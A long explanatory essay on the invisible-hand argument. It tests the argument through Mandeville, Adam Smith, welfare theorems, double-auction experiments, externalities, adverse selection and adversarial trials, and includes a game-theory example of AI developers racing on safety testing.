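# Does competition between self-interested actors produce good outcomes? The invisible-hand argument and the race to build advanced AI

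## The argument and the concepts needed to test it

The invisible-hand argument is that people and firms competing in their own interest produce results that are good for everyone, though none of them aims at this. The phrase "invisible hand" comes from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and economist, and the argument is best known as a defence of free markets. Theorists also apply it outside markets. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, lists the separation of powers, free speech and trials between opposing parties among the institutions defended this way. He adds that other theorists have attacked the argument in each of these fields, and that few have compared the fields.

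The invisible-hand argument says that competition between self-interested actors produces good outcomes. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, compete for customers, investors and staff. If the argument holds for them, their rivalry will tend to produce useful and safe systems. Otherwise, each may take risks it would rather avoid because the others are taking them. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has appealed to Adam Smith.

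The argument has these steps:

1. Each competitor does whatever it expects to bring it the greatest reward.
2. Under the rules of the competition, a competitor earns more by giving other people more of what they want.
3. So each competitor serves other people, whether or not it cares about them.
4. The harm that competitors do along the way is smaller than the good.
5. So the competition as a whole produces good results.

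Call line 5 the outcome claim. Many competitors go on to a further conclusion, the permission claim:

6. So a competitor may do what the competition rewards, even where the same act would otherwise be wrong.

The argument is better tested at lines 2 and 4 than at line 1, which critics often attack by saying that people are less selfish than economists think. Line 1 is true of a burglar as well as a baker. The baker differs from the burglar because he is paid for bread and few people suffer from the baking. Lines 2 and 4 cover these differences, and both depend on the rules.

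### Where the argument comes from

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in London, gave the idea its most offensive form in his poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705). It describes a rich and powerful colony of bees in which every trade cheats. Lawyers stir up quarrels for the fees, physicians care more for fame than for their patients, and the bees who sell manure bulk it out with stones and mortar. Yet the whole is "a Paradice", and the very poor live better than the rich had lived before. The bees grumble about one another's dishonesty until Jove loses patience and makes them all honest. Debtors then pay up, so the lawyers leave, and the locksmiths and jailers follow. Nobody runs up bills for fine clothes and houses any more, so the weavers and builders are ruined. The much smaller hive beats off its enemies but loses many thousands of bees, and the survivors retire to a hollow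 tree.

Mandeville reissued the poem in 1714 inside a longer book, *The Fable of the Bees: Or, Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. In the poem's moral, he calls vice beneficial "When it's by Justice lopt and bound", as a vine bears well when tied and cut. The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733)* quotes another sentence, in which he credits the benefits to "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician". Scholars still dispute how much management he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* contrasts the editor F. B. Kaye, who thought he believed in laissez-faire, with the economist Jacob Viner, who thought he was a convinced mercantilist, someone who wants the state to steer trade. On either reading, Mandeville thought that people could pursue their interests industriously only once written laws protected persons and property.

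Mandeville counts the work of locksmiths and jailers as part of the hive's prosperity, though a hive without thieves has no use for locks. The honest bees lose wealth, numbers and splendour but end up "Blest with content", so whether they are worse off depends on what one measures.

Smith was more careful. He used the phrase once in each of his two main books (Cass, 2025, *In Search of the Invisible Hand*), and neither passage contains a general theory of competition. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he describes a proud landlord who surveys his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest. The landlord can eat no more than a peasant, so he has to give the rest to the people who cook for him, look after his palace and make his trinkets. Smith concludes that the rich are "led by an invisible hand" to spread the necessaries of life nearly as evenly as if everyone had owned an equal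 share of the land. The story is about distribution and involves no rivals. Its conclusion also looks doubtful, since a landlord who can't eat the whole harvest can still turn his wheat fields into a deer park.

The invisible-hand passage comes from a chapter of Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that argues against limits on imports. Smith asks where a merchant will put his capital. If profits are equal or nearly equal, the merchant keeps it at home, where he can watch it, knows the people he deals with, and knows the law if one of them cheats him. An Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon will even pay to unload and reload some of it in Amsterdam so that he can see it. The merchant also picks the line of business whose product is worth most, because his profit rises with its value. A nation's annual income is the value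 of everything that such businesses produce, so each merchant raises that income as far as he can, though he intends only his own security and gain. Smith adds that the merchant "frequently" does more for society this way than when he means to, which is a much weaker claim than that he always does.

Smith concludes that statesmen should not tell people where to invest. But in this chapter he also describes self-interest doing harm. Merchants and manufacturers, he observes, gain the most from the import bans he is attacking. He mentions the Dutch founder of a woollen works at Abbeville, who stipulated that nobody should open a similar works within thirty leagues. Businesses often want to be free of competition, and where the rules allow it, they can earn more without serving anybody well.

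Twentieth-century economists turned these remarks into a principle. *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand* (Kennedy, 2009) dates this reinvention from the 1930s and 1940s onwards. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* (1948) brought the principle to students. Samuelson wrote that Smith had proclaimed a "mystical principle" by which each person's selfishness achieves "the best good of all" (quoted in College of Coastal Georgia's *The Invisible Hand That Never Was*). But Samuelson thought this conclusion had done almost as much harm as good.

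Milton Friedman and George Stigler, economists at the University of Chicago, had fewer reservations. Friedman used "the invisible hand" to describe how prices coordinate the voluntary acts of millions of people without central direction, as the political theorist Glory Liu recounts in Good Authority's *How the Chicago School changed the meaning of Adam Smith's invisible hand*. Stigler credited Smith with "a theorem of almost unlimited power on the behavior of man". *Adam Smith and the Chicago School* (Medema 2006) shows that Stigler also read Smith's remarks about national wealth as if they were about efficiency in the modern sense. Viner, who had taught both men, instead read Smith as saying that self-interest governed the market, while good results in the rest of life came from sympathy, conscience and the desire for approval. In 1971 Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn published a proof that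 markets reach efficient results under special conditions.

Historians can show that Smith never made the wide argument. They cannot show in that way that it is false.

### Good results and permission to act

The step from line 5 to line 6 needs its own argument. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines professionals who routinely take that step, such as lawyers who deceive, business managers who exploit, and officials who enforce unjust laws. They claim that their roles permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum finds these claims weaker than the professionals suppose.

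Mandeville's manure trade shows how the outcome claim can be true while the permission claim is false. Suppose farmers do better with several competing sellers than with one, so the outcome claim holds for that market. It does not follow that a seller may mix stones into the load. The farmers gain because the sellers undercut one another's prices, not because of the stones, and they would do better still if a court punished the trick. Even an act that helps bring about the good result may wrong somebody. If a seller cuts his price by making small children carry the loads, the farmers benefit, but the children still have a legitimate complaint.

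Joseph Heath, a philosopher who defends a limited permission for firms to pursue profit, grants part of this. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, as reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that self-interest alone does not make markets efficient. Without regulation and some self-restraint, firms will push costs onto others and profit from what their customers do not know. So a permission that rests on good results does not extend to conduct that undermines those results. The same applies to AI developers. The world may well be better off with five developers than with one, but that alone does not entitle any of them to skip a safety test.

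### What counts as a good outcome

Economists usually start from Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. This is a weak standard. If ten loaves are divided between two hungry people, every division that uses up the loaves is efficient, including one that gives all ten to the same person.

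Total welfare, the sum of everyone's well-being, is a more demanding standard. A hungry person benefits more from a first loaf than from a tenth, so total welfare is higher when two hungry people get five loaves each than when one gets ten and the other gets none. But someone who cares only about the total must also approve of ruining one person whenever the rest gain enough from it, so whether the distribution is fair is a separate question. Mandeville's views on labour show the difference. He held that commerce made the poorest more comfortable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also thought the state should want the poor uneducated and without savings, so that need would keep them working. Few people would call a country run this way fair, though it might be efficient and rich overall.

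By any of these standards, a competition can go wrong because of an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people who have no part in the decision or the deal. Suppose a dyer and a draper make a deal worth 3 to one and 2 to the other, but the dye pollutes a river and does 8 worth of harm to the village downstream. The dyer and the draper both acted sensibly, yet the three parties together are 3 worse off. If an AI model helped a criminal build a weapon, the victims would be in the village's position, since they neither sold nor bought the model.

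How the prize is divided also matters. A baker with the second-best bread in town still sells bread, but in a contest all or most of the prize goes to whoever comes first or ranks highest. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 10, and each can spend 3 on extra effort. If neither spends, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. If only one spends, that rival wins and clears 7, while the other gets nothing. So both spend, each again has an even chance, and each clears 2 on average. Whether the extra effort is wasted depends on how it affects everyone else. If each rival's effort also produces knowledge worth 4 to the public, the public gains 8, while the rivals together are 6 worse off than if neither had spent.

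When both rivals spend, they are in equilibrium, which means that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Self-interested actors tend to stay in an equilibrium, whether or not the outcome is good.

### Two developers, careful or hasty

In a hypothetical example, two AI developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be hasty and skip some. The invented numbers below show what each developer gets, with A's number first.

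**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from care and 2 from haste. A does better by being hasty in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both are hasty and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by defecting (here, being hasty) whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Mutual haste is the only equilibrium in the table and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

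Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from care and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from haste. Haste is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A gets 4 from haste and only 3 from care.

Something has to change the payoffs. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, would do this if it penalized haste by more than 1. Repeated rounds can do it too. If each developer stays careful until the other is hasty, and is hasty in every round after that, neither gains by being hasty first as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. That chance may be lower in a race that ends when somebody wins.

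The table leaves out outsiders, who may benefit from the dilemma. Ordinary price competition, for example, works through a prisoner's dilemma among the sellers. Two bakers would both earn more if both charged a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. Their payoffs have the same structure as the AI developers', with a low price in place of haste, and their customers pay less for bread. If haste among AI developers is a problem, it is because outsiders lose from it too.

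Now change the numbers.

**An assurance game**

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is hasty** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to match B's choice. If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 2 from haste; if B is hasty, A gets 0 from care and 1 from haste. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each actor wants to cooperate provided that the other does. It has two equilibria, both careful or both hasty, and both developers prefer the careful one. If *p* is the probability that B is careful, A can expect 3*p* from care and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from haste, so care is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. If each developer thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful, both will be careful without the need for a penalty.

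A promise may not be enough to earn that trust. Even a developer that secretly planned to be hasty would have a reason to promise care, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival is careful. Each developer would therefore want evidence, such as a look at the other's tests.

Whether two developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how a developer fares when it is hasty and its rival is careful. If coming first wins a contest, and most of the damage from a failure would fall on outsiders, the hasty developer does better than it would by being careful, and the two face a prisoner's dilemma. If the damage would come back to the hasty developer, because its customers would leave or its own staff would be among the victims, they may be in an assurance game. The two may also see their situation differently. If one believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will be hasty,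 and a rival that expects this will be hasty too, even if it would gladly have matched the other's care.

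## Ordinary markets: when competition serves buyers and sellers

The invisible-hand argument is strongest for markets in ordinary goods. Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and four sellers can each supply one. The buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and each will pay up to that value. The sellers' costs are 2, 4, 7 and 8, and none will sell below cost.

If the price is 5, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers will supply one, so one of the buyers offers more to avoid going without. If the price is 7.50, three sellers compete for two buyers, and one of them cuts his price. Supply matches demand only when the price is between 6 and 7. The sellers with costs of 2 and 4 then sell to the buyers who value a unit at 10 and 8. At a price of 6.50, the two buyers gain 3.50 and 1.50 and the two sellers gain 4.50 and 2.50, for a total of 12.

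No other set of trades produces a larger total. Each trade adds the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, and the price only divides that difference between them. A third trade would bring in the buyer who values a unit at 6 and the seller whose cost is 7, so it would lower the total by 1.

Voluntary exchange alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose the same eight people meet in private pairs. The buyer at 10 meets the seller at 8, the buyer at 8 meets the seller at 7, the buyer at 6 meets the seller at 4, and the buyer at 4 meets the seller at 2. Every pair can agree on a price that benefits both people, but the total gain is only 7. Competition raises it to 12, because the buyers at 10 and 8 outbid the other buyers and the sellers at 2 and 4 undercut the other sellers. The four people left without a trade would have preferred the private pairs. The winners gain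 enough to compensate them, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

### The first welfare theorem

Under the first welfare theorem, which extends this result to a whole economy with many goods, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and choices at which supply equals demand for every good and nobody wants to choose differently. In *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (Debreu 2013, first published in 1954), the second condition means that no consumer can do better without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Welfare Economics* (1987) credits Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow with the first rigorous versions of the theorem, published between 1934 and 1951.

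To prove this, suppose that a different way of producing and dividing goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off.

1. At the market prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than she had to spend. Otherwise she would have bought them already.
2. Everybody else's new goods must cost at least as much as they had to spend. If Bob's cost less, he could have bought them and used the change to get something better still.
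3. So the new goods together cost more than everybody's income together.
4. People's income comes from what they own and from the profits of firms. Each firm already makes the largest profit it can at these prices, so no other way of running the firms would make the economy's goods worth more.
5. So the proposal needs goods worth more than the economy can supply, which is impossible.

Let *p* be the list of market prices, *w* a person's income and *x* the goods that the proposal would give that person. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the sum of *p·x* over all people is greater than the sum of *w*, but step 4 implies that it cannot be.

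The proof doesn't require anyone to care about the common good or understand the economy. The efficient outcome it establishes would also be very unlikely to happen by luck. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics observes that if people made their decisions by throwing darts, the chance of hitting an efficient outcome would be zero.

But the theorem holds only under strong assumptions.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
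|---|---|
| Every buyer and seller takes the price as given | Monopolies, cartels and anyone large enough to move the price |
| People's choices affect others only through prices | Pollution, and also envy or concern about what others consume |
| There are no public goods | Goods such as lighthouses and national defence, which people can use without paying |
| Everything people care about has a market | Risks that nobody will insure, and deals with people not yet born |
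| Buyers and sellers know what they are trading | Hidden defects |
| Everybody would always like a little more of something | People who leave money unspent because they want nothing else |
| The economy reaches equilibrium | Lasting shortages and gluts |
| Tastes and technology stay fixed | Wants that advertisers create, and new inventions |

The first theorem does not establish that an equilibrium exists. In 1954 Arrow and Debreu proved that one exists under further conditions, for example if everybody starts with some of every good that can be sold.

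Economists can use the assumptions as a checklist. *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, concludes that if a market economy is inefficient, at least one assumption must be false. The assumptions also support different lines of the invisible-hand argument. Line 2, that a competitor earns more by giving people more of what they want, fails for a monopolist who earns more by selling less and for a seller who earns more by hiding a defect. Line 4, that the harm is smaller than the good, can fail because of pollution even if every customer is satisfied.

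### How traders find the price

The theorem describes an economy that is already in equilibrium. It does not explain how people get there, and nobody in the market with eight traders knows all eight values and costs. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them act on it without collecting it in one place. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users economize. They do not need to know whether a mine closed or someone elsewhere found a new use for tin.

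The same thing happens in the small market. Suppose the seller with a cost of 2 can no longer supply anything. The remaining sellers have costs of 4, 7 and 8, and supply now matches demand at a price between 7 and 8. The seller with a cost of 7 previously sold nothing but now makes a sale, and he only has to compare the new price with his own cost. To get the same result, a planner would have to ask everybody for their numbers, and the sellers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs. In a competitive market, a seller who does that may lose the sale to somebody cheaper.

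Hayek's argument doesn't show whether a small group of real people would find the right price. Edward Chamberlin, a Harvard economist, tested this with his students in an experiment he published in 1948. The students walked around and bargained in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the traders obtained only a fraction of the possible gain.

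In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Vernon Smith (1962) randomly divided his subjects, most of them undergraduates, into buyers and sellers and gave each a card with a private number. A buyer's number was the most he could pay, and a seller's was the least he could accept. Anyone could raise a hand and publicly call out an offer, which anyone on the other side could accept. Economists call this a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices. Trading took place in periods of five to ten minutes. People who traded dropped out until the next period, which everyone started with the same number.

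In the first test, Vernon Smith predicted six trades at $2.00. Buyers' values went as high as $3.25 and sellers' costs as low as 75 cents, so prices could have varied widely. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth. The standard deviation of prices around the prediction fell from 11.8 percent of the predicted price to 3.5 percent. Smith also predicted that five buyers and five sellers would make no trades, and over the five periods only one of those buyers and one of those sellers traded, once each.

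Prices moved strongly towards the predicted level in eight of the ten tests. In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, so the price should have fallen to $3.10 and left the sellers with no profit. It settled about 20 cents higher because the sellers held out for more. Vernon Smith's subjects were not playing for money, and he suspected that a seller had little reason to make a sale that brought no profit. When he repeated the design with cash payments, the stronger self-interest brought the price closer to the prediction, and every trade in the third period took place at $3.10.

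In the other exception, Vernon Smith allowed only sellers to name prices, as in an ordinary shop. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 in the first period and then watched later prices fall to $2.00. After that they refused high offers, and the average price stayed below the predicted $2.25. When he let buyers name prices again, the change of rule moved prices back towards the prediction, even though the people were the same and just as self-interested.

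Vernon Smith concluded that even a small market tends towards the competitive price as long as the organizer prevents collusion and makes all bids, offers and trades public. Sellers would often prefer to be free to collude and to keep this information private.

### Traders who bid at random

Vernon Smith's subjects were trying to make a profit, so his experiments could not fully separate the effect of self-interest from the effect of the rules. Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tried to separate the two in 1993 by replacing the people with computer programs that were not designed to maximize anything.

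Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recounts that the idea came from a course on automated trading he taught at Carnegie Mellon University, where his students wrote trading programs and challenged him to enter one. He and Gode wrote a program with a single line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not learn. They ran six copies as buyers and six as sellers in a double auction where theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Prices varied more than they did among students but ended up near that range, and the programs obtained about 99 percent of the possible gain. Sunder and Gode assumed they had made a mistake and spent months looking for it.

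They also tested programs that could bid any price, even at a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their results for five markets with different values and costs. Each number is the percentage of the largest possible total gain that the traders obtained. The private pairs at the start of this section would score 58 percent, since they gained 7 out of 12.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
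|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

Random bidders that avoided losses did about as well as people in four of the markets and better in the fifth. They did well because the auction matches the highest bid with the lowest offer, and the buyers and sellers who should trade usually make those bids and offers. In the market with eight traders, for example, a buyer who values a unit at 10 and bids at random between 0 and 10 will bid above 6 four times in ten. A buyer who values it at 8 will do so one time in four, and a buyer who values it at 6 never will. The high scores also depend on a rule in Gode and Sunder's version of the auction, in which each trade cancelled all the other bids and offers, so that everybody drew new numbers.

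Sunder concludes that a kind of intelligence lies in the rules of the market rather than in the traders. But he also found that in a simple market with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited supply of people who should not trade, random bidders can capture as little as about 80 percent of the possible gains from trade.

Gjerstad and Shachat reject the conclusion. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget limit that the market imposes, but a real buyer often has more money than the good is worth to him. To stop him from overpaying, an organizer would have to find out what the good was worth to him and confiscate the rest of his money. The ban therefore describes how the traders behave rather than a rule of the market. These traders are minimally self-interested, because they never accept a bad deal. The table supports this objection, since the programs obtained less than half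 of the possible gain in one market when they could make losses.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. The typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 among the random traders and 1.70 among human traders. They point out that nobody would say wheat prices had converged if one buyer paid $624 for a contract in the morning and the next paid $371. The random traders also divided the gains less well. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that, by Gode and Sunder's own account, the random traders' individual profits were further from the predicted profits than the human traders' were.

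A tournament in 1990 tested the opposite extreme. Researchers and people from industry entered 30 trading programs, and the organizers at the Santa Fe Institute paid prizes in proportion to profit. The winning program let the others negotiate until a bid and an offer were close, then took the deal. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, when later experiments let profitable programs multiply, this one became the majority and the overall gain fell. A market works badly when it is full of programs that wait for others to make the first offer.

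So self-interest matters in a double auction, but traders need only enough of it to refuse deals that would make them worse off. Pursuing profit more cleverly may bring prices closer together, or it may reduce the total gains from trade. But these experiments all fix values and costs in advance. Outside the laboratory, a baker who wants to earn more can look for a cheaper oven or try to bake a better loaf, which a random bidder would never do. The experiments therefore support the claim that rules matter a great deal for trade in existing goods, but they provide much less evidence about where new goods come from.

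### Harm to outsiders

All of these traders affected only one another. Now suppose that each unit sold in the market with eight traders does 5 worth of harm to people who neither buy nor sell it. The traders have no reason to behave differently, so they still make two trades and gain 12. The outsiders lose 10, which leaves a total gain of 2. If only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 had traded, they would have gained 8 and the outsiders would have lost 5, for a total gain of 3. The second trade lowers the total because it harms outsiders by 5 and gains its buyer and seller only 4.

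Hayek's argument does not help here. The outsiders know about the harm, but they have no part in the trade, so their knowledge does not affect the price.

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm that each additional unit does to others. A tax of 5 on each sale raises the sellers' costs from 2, 4, 7 and 8 to 7, 9, 12 and 13. Supply now matches demand at a price between 8 and 9, and only one trade takes place. At 8.50, the buyer and the seller each gain 1.50, the government collects 5 and the outsiders lose 5. The total is 3 again. The traders are as selfish as before, but they now do better by stopping after one trade. The outsiders are still worse off than with no trade, unless the government gives them the 5 it collects.

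The government does not need to measure the harm exactly, because in this example any charge between 4 and 8 prevents the second trade and still allows the first. A charge of 3 would change nothing, while a charge of 9 would prevent both trades and reduce the total to 0, which is worse than having no charge.

Ronald Coase, a British economist, thought that a tax might be unnecessary. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics explains his view that clear legal rights would be enough if people could bargain without cost. If the sellers have the right to do the harm, the outsiders would offer between 4 and 5 to stop the second trade, and the two traders would accept because that trade is worth only 4 to them. If the outsiders have the right to be free of the harm, the first pair of traders can afford to pay them 5 for permission, but the second pair cannot. One trade takes place either way, but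 the outsiders are much better off when they have the right.

Two neighboring factories can bargain easily. Bargaining is harder when the harm falls on a million people, and impossible for future generations. Somebody has to find and organize the million people, and each of them has little reason to pay for a deal that will protect everybody.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A market can also fail without harming anyone outside it. The American economist George Akerlof showed how in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), named after the American term for a bad used car. Suppose owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers cannot tell. The cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold.

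At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $2,000. If the price falls to $1,500, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw them. The average remaining car is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,500 either. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car for sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer. No cars are sold, because the price is always higher than the average car's value to buyers.

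The trouble arises because owners can judge the quality of their cars and buyers can't. If owners couldn't either, each would expect his car to be worth $1,000 to him and would sell it for $1,250. Buyers would pay that price because the cars would be worth $1,500 to them on average.

Mandeville's manure sellers could ruin their trade in the same way. If farmers cannot detect the stones, they will pay every seller only what an average load is worth. An honest seller has higher costs and gets no higher price, so he goes out of business, and then the average load gets worse. Here competition drives out the sellers who serve their customers best. Akerlof counted the loss of honest sellers as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheated buyers lose.

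Sellers can often fix such a market. A dealer who offers a guarantee pays if the car breaks down, so a guarantee costs less to offer on a good car than on a bad one. A well-known firm risks losing future sales if it sells bad products. Sellers can also pay for an inspection, which helps if the inspector is honest and the buyers do not want a false certificate themselves.

### Whether a perfect market needs morality

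The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of the permission claim limited to perfect markets in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a market meeting every assumption of the first welfare theorem would be a "morally free zone", where traders could pursue their own interest without moral restraint.

Gauthier thinks of morality as limits on self-interest that rational people would accept because everybody does better with them. Two hasty AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to want such limits, since both would do better if both were careful. Traders in a perfect market have no such reason, because their equilibrium is already Pareto efficient, meaning that any limit that helped one of them would hurt another. Gauthier adds that nobody in such a market could complain of unfair treatment, because everybody trades voluntarily, nobody harms anyone else,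 and each person receives the value of what he contributes.

Gauthier's argument assumes that traders do not use force or fraud and that they have a right to what they bring to the market, so much of morality must be in place before trading begins. By his own reasoning, traders should also restrain themselves when a market is imperfect. His argument therefore does not justify a dyer who pollutes a river or someone who sells a car with a hidden defect. Heath reasons similarly that firms should not profit from what their customers do not know. Since every real market breaks some of the argument's assumptions, it never gives traders full permission to pursue their own interests in practice.

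The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen observed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can be Pareto efficient and still be "perfectly disgusting", with some people starving while others live in luxury.

The objection applies even to the market with eight traders. The buyers' values measure what they would pay, and people with more money can pay more. If the good is bread, the buyer at 10 may be a rich man who wants to feed his ducks, while the buyer at 4 has only 4 and has not eaten since yesterday. The rich man gets the bread, which maximizes the total gain measured in money but probably not in well-being.

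Gauthier could reply that the unfairness lies in what people own before they trade, not in the trade itself. If the hungry buyer is poor because somebody robbed him, the robbery was wrong, and the baker who later sells to the highest bidder does not add to that wrong. This answers the charge that the baker acts unjustly, but it does not make the result better. It also implies that people who are poor through bad luck have no complaint against anybody.

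Economists have another reply, the second welfare theorem. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, almost any efficient outcome can arise from competition if the government first transfers wealth between people in the right way. This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first, including conditions on people's tastes and on firms' methods of production. If it applies, the government can pursue fairness without giving up markets. For example, it could give the hungry buyer enough money to outbid the man with the ducks, without interfering with the bakers.

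But the transfers must be lump sums, amounts that people cannot change by behaving differently. A tax on wages is not a lump sum, because people can avoid some of it by working less. To set fair lump sums, a government would have to know how much each person could earn, and people who expected to pay more would have a reason to hide their abilities. Sen raised this difficulty himself, and doubted that governments would make transfers large enough to remove severe inequality. In practice, governments tax wages, profits and purchases, and accept some loss of efficiency in return for a fairer distribution.

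## Trials: whether two partisan lawyers bring out the truth

Many people think the truth comes out when lawyers compete for a verdict, even if neither lawyer is seeking it. In an adversarial trial, the usual kind in England and the United States, each side's lawyer looks for evidence, chooses what to present and questions the other side's witnesses. A judge or jury that took no part in the search then decides. In an inquisitorial trial, the usual kind in continental Europe, Latin America and Japan, the judge actively helps gather the evidence. The two kinds are less distinct in practice. Emons and Fluet (2009) note in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* that the parties in civil cases supply most of the evidence even in countries with inquisitorial courts.

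The American legal scholar Monroe Freedman argued in 1970 that a court is most likely to hear all the relevant facts if each side has a skilled advocate who investigates and presents them from a partisan point of view. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) set out to test this claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. Another American legal scholar, Lon Fuller, argued that adversarial presentation protects against bias, because an impartial inquirer tends to form a theory early and then interpret everything according to it, whereas two advocates keep both theories under consideration until the end.

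Line 1 of the invisible-hand argument, that competitors do whatever earns them most, is about as true of lawyers as of bakers. Line 3, that each competitor serves other people, is harder to apply to lawyers. A baker can prosper without anyone eating badly, but if a case has a right answer, one lawyer can win only if the court gets it wrong. That lawyer helps the court only by forcing the opponent to make a better case. The claim that competition produces good outcomes therefore has to rest on the combined effect of both lawyers' work.

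Line 2, that the rules reward good service, is also weaker in court. Someone who buys stale bread soon finds out and changes bakers, but jurors seldom learn whether they convicted the right man. The opposing lawyer therefore has to expose bad evidence before the verdict, and he can do so only if he has the means.

### What a party's silence reveals

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can learn everything from people with a stake in the decision. They assumed the information is verifiable, so a party can hide a fact but can't forge one.

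Suppose a homeowner sues a builder for damage to his house, and the damage is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30. The owner has a survey that proves the amount, and he can show it to the judge or withhold it. The judge awards the damage she expects. If she infers nothing from his withholding the survey, she awards the average, 15, when he does so. He therefore shows the survey when the damage is 20 or 30 and withholds it when the damage is 0 or 10.

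A more suspicious judge reasons as follows:

1. An owner with damage of 30 would show the survey, so silence means 0, 10 or 20, which average 10.
2. An owner with damage of 20 would then show it too, so silence means 0 or 10, which average 5.
3. An owner with damage of 10 would then also show it, so silence means 0.

This judge learns the truth from a single partisan, so competition adds nothing. The trusting judge needs competition to learn it. If the builder also has a copy of the survey, he will show it when the damage is 0 or 10, and the owner will show his when it is 20 or 30, so one of them always reveals the amount to the court.

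Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusions more generally. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both what facts might exist and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition isn't generally sufficient, but it can make up for her lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

Real people resemble the trusting judge. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of silence, so those with bad news often kept it to themselves. Behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure when the researchers revealed the hidden information after each round. Jurors get no such practice, so they have a greater need for an opposing lawyer who has a copy of the survey.

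Competition can even reduce disclosure when neither side can reveal the other's information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two drug companies, each able to reveal only how well its own drug works. Each drug works well for one patient in five. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only a drug that will probably work for them. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival to 40 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies stay silent and patients learn nothing.

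If each company could also reveal the other's results, it would do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can leave people less informed than collusion, depending on what the competitors want, unless each competitor could alone reveal as much as all of them together. Courts come closer to this condition when they make each party hand over documents to the other before trial.

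### Who searches harder

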